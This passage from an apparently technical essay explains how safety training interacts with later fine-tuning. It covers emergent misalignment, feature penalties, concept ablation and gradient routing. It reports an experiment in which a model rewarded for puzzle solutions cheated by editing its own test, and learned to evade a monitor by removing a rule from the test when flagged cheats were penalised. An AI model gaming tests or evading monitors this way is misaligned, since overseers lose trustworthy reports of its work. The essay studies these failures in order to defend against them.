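where S is the probability of an aligned response, pᵢ⁺ is the probability of token i among aligned responses, and pᵢ⁻ is its probability among the others. A negative value pushes the model away from alignment. If S is 0.99 and every aligned response begins with the same token, the first term is −0.99. With ten equally common openings it is only −0.099. Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to reverse than varied ones.

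Huang and colleagues compared four sets of safe answers, from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster in a second stage of training, even when that stage used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Harmless data can therefore weaken safety too. One possible reason is that a model trained on a stock refusal also assigns some probability to refusing ordinary requests, and training on Alpaca corrects this.

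The earlier training did leave a trace. When the models returned to the safe answers, those with a longer first stage relearned them faster, although all had started the final stage with similar scores. Misalignment left the same kind of trace. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of harmful training could bring misalignment back after such a repair. As with Kamin's blocked rats, the speed of relearning revealed an effect of earlier training that an ordinary test had missed. This effect differs from blocking because it helps a lost behaviour return but does not prevent the loss.

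The theory applies to fine-tuning on limited data. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly. Their results are consistent with the theory's predictions but do not rule out other explanations.

### Penalising the features behind misalignment

Security vectors and inoculation adapters reduce the error by supplying the harmful behaviour during training. Another approach leaves the error in place but prevents the model from using one particular method of reducing it.

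Penalizing a route through a network and supplying the output with a frozen adapter have increasingly different effects as training goes on. Suppose two routes can each produce the target output of 1, but one learns a hundred times more slowly. With squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the fast route would normally learn nearly everything within 50 steps. If a penalty holds the fast route at zero, the slow route's output reaches 0.10 after 100 steps, 0.63 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 5,000. If a frozen adapter supplies the whole output instead, there is no error, so neither route learns anything.

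Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised changes in 20 internal features. They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the original Llama-3.1-8B with a copy that bad financial advice had made misaligned. They kept features that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. During fine-tuning, each feature linked to misalignment then added a penalty of

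λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current strength, z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature. Features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned get the reverse penalty.

Averaged over six kinds of harmful data, the method cut emergent misalignment by 93 percent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 percent. The features came from financial advice data but also worked for health, legal and other data. Random features gave no such protection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that, in these tests, the method balanced safety and task performance better than inoculation prompting or preventative steering.

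These figures are for a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether later layers, which the penalty did not reach, were responsible. Misalignment still returned when they froze those layers, but disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, so the signal was already present by that layer. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower, so it had apparently returned through features the first penalty did not cover.

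Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by removing chosen directions from the activations during training. For a direction u of length 1, it replaces the activations h with

h − (h · u)u

The developer removes that direction only during training, so the model cannot use it to fit the data. This blocks the direction completely instead of just discouraging its use, but the error remains, and the model could still reduce it through other directions. Grant and colleagues' gradient experiment gives some reason for concern, because models learned to be evil almost as well without the gradient along the main evil direction.

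### Giving the harmful behaviour its own parameters

Gradient routing lets the model learn the harmful behaviour, but in parameters that the developer will delete. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used labels on the training data to decide which parameters each example could change. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and sent learning from stories about forests to extra neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, deleting these neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones did.

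Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The extra neurons also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. This is blocking, although the extra neurons and the rest of the network train together. A comparison with another method supports the explanation. That method used separate modules for the labelled forest stories and everything else, with only one active at a time. It showed no absorption, as we would expect if A must be active on the examples that train B. However, gradient routing also made predictions for other stories worse.

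In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return a program that tested its solution, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor could detect tests that always passed, but not other cheats, such as removing a rule from the test. The researchers added two adapters to the model and later removed one. Responses that the monitor flagged changed only the adapter that would be removed, while other responses changed both. The researchers also trained the adapter they meant to keep by itself on coding problems that offered no way to cheat.

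| Method | Responses that cheated after training |
|---|---|
| Penalising flagged responses | About 26%, by removing a rule from the test |
| Training both adapters on every response, then removing one | About 22% |
| Gradient routing, before removing the adapter | Up to 38% |
| Gradient routing, after removing the adapter | Nearly zero |

The penalty taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed. With gradient routing, undetected kinds of cheating never became more common, even before the researchers removed the adapter. One likely reason is that detectable cheats still earned full reward, so undetected ones offered little advantage. If so, the removable adapter acted as the blocking cue. In a version where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked equally well.

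### Which later training a safe disposition should resist

The expected effect of a safe disposition depends on how well it predicts the new data and on whether the model writes its own training examples.

| Later training | Expected resistance |
|---|---|
| Varied, harmless examples | Usually strong, but weaker if the earlier safety training was narrow |
| Examples that fit both a good and a bad motive | Strong in fine-tuning if the good motive came first and no examples contradict it; uncertain in reinforcement learning |
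| Openly harmful answers written by someone else | A delay, but no blocking |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards harm | Strong at first, while the model rarely produces harmful responses |

A developer therefore has to remove openly harmful data or use something else that predicts the harm, such as an inoculation prompt or adapter. Searching ambiguous data for the few examples that contradict the good motive is worthwhile, since 164 of them were enough to reverse the charter model's choices.
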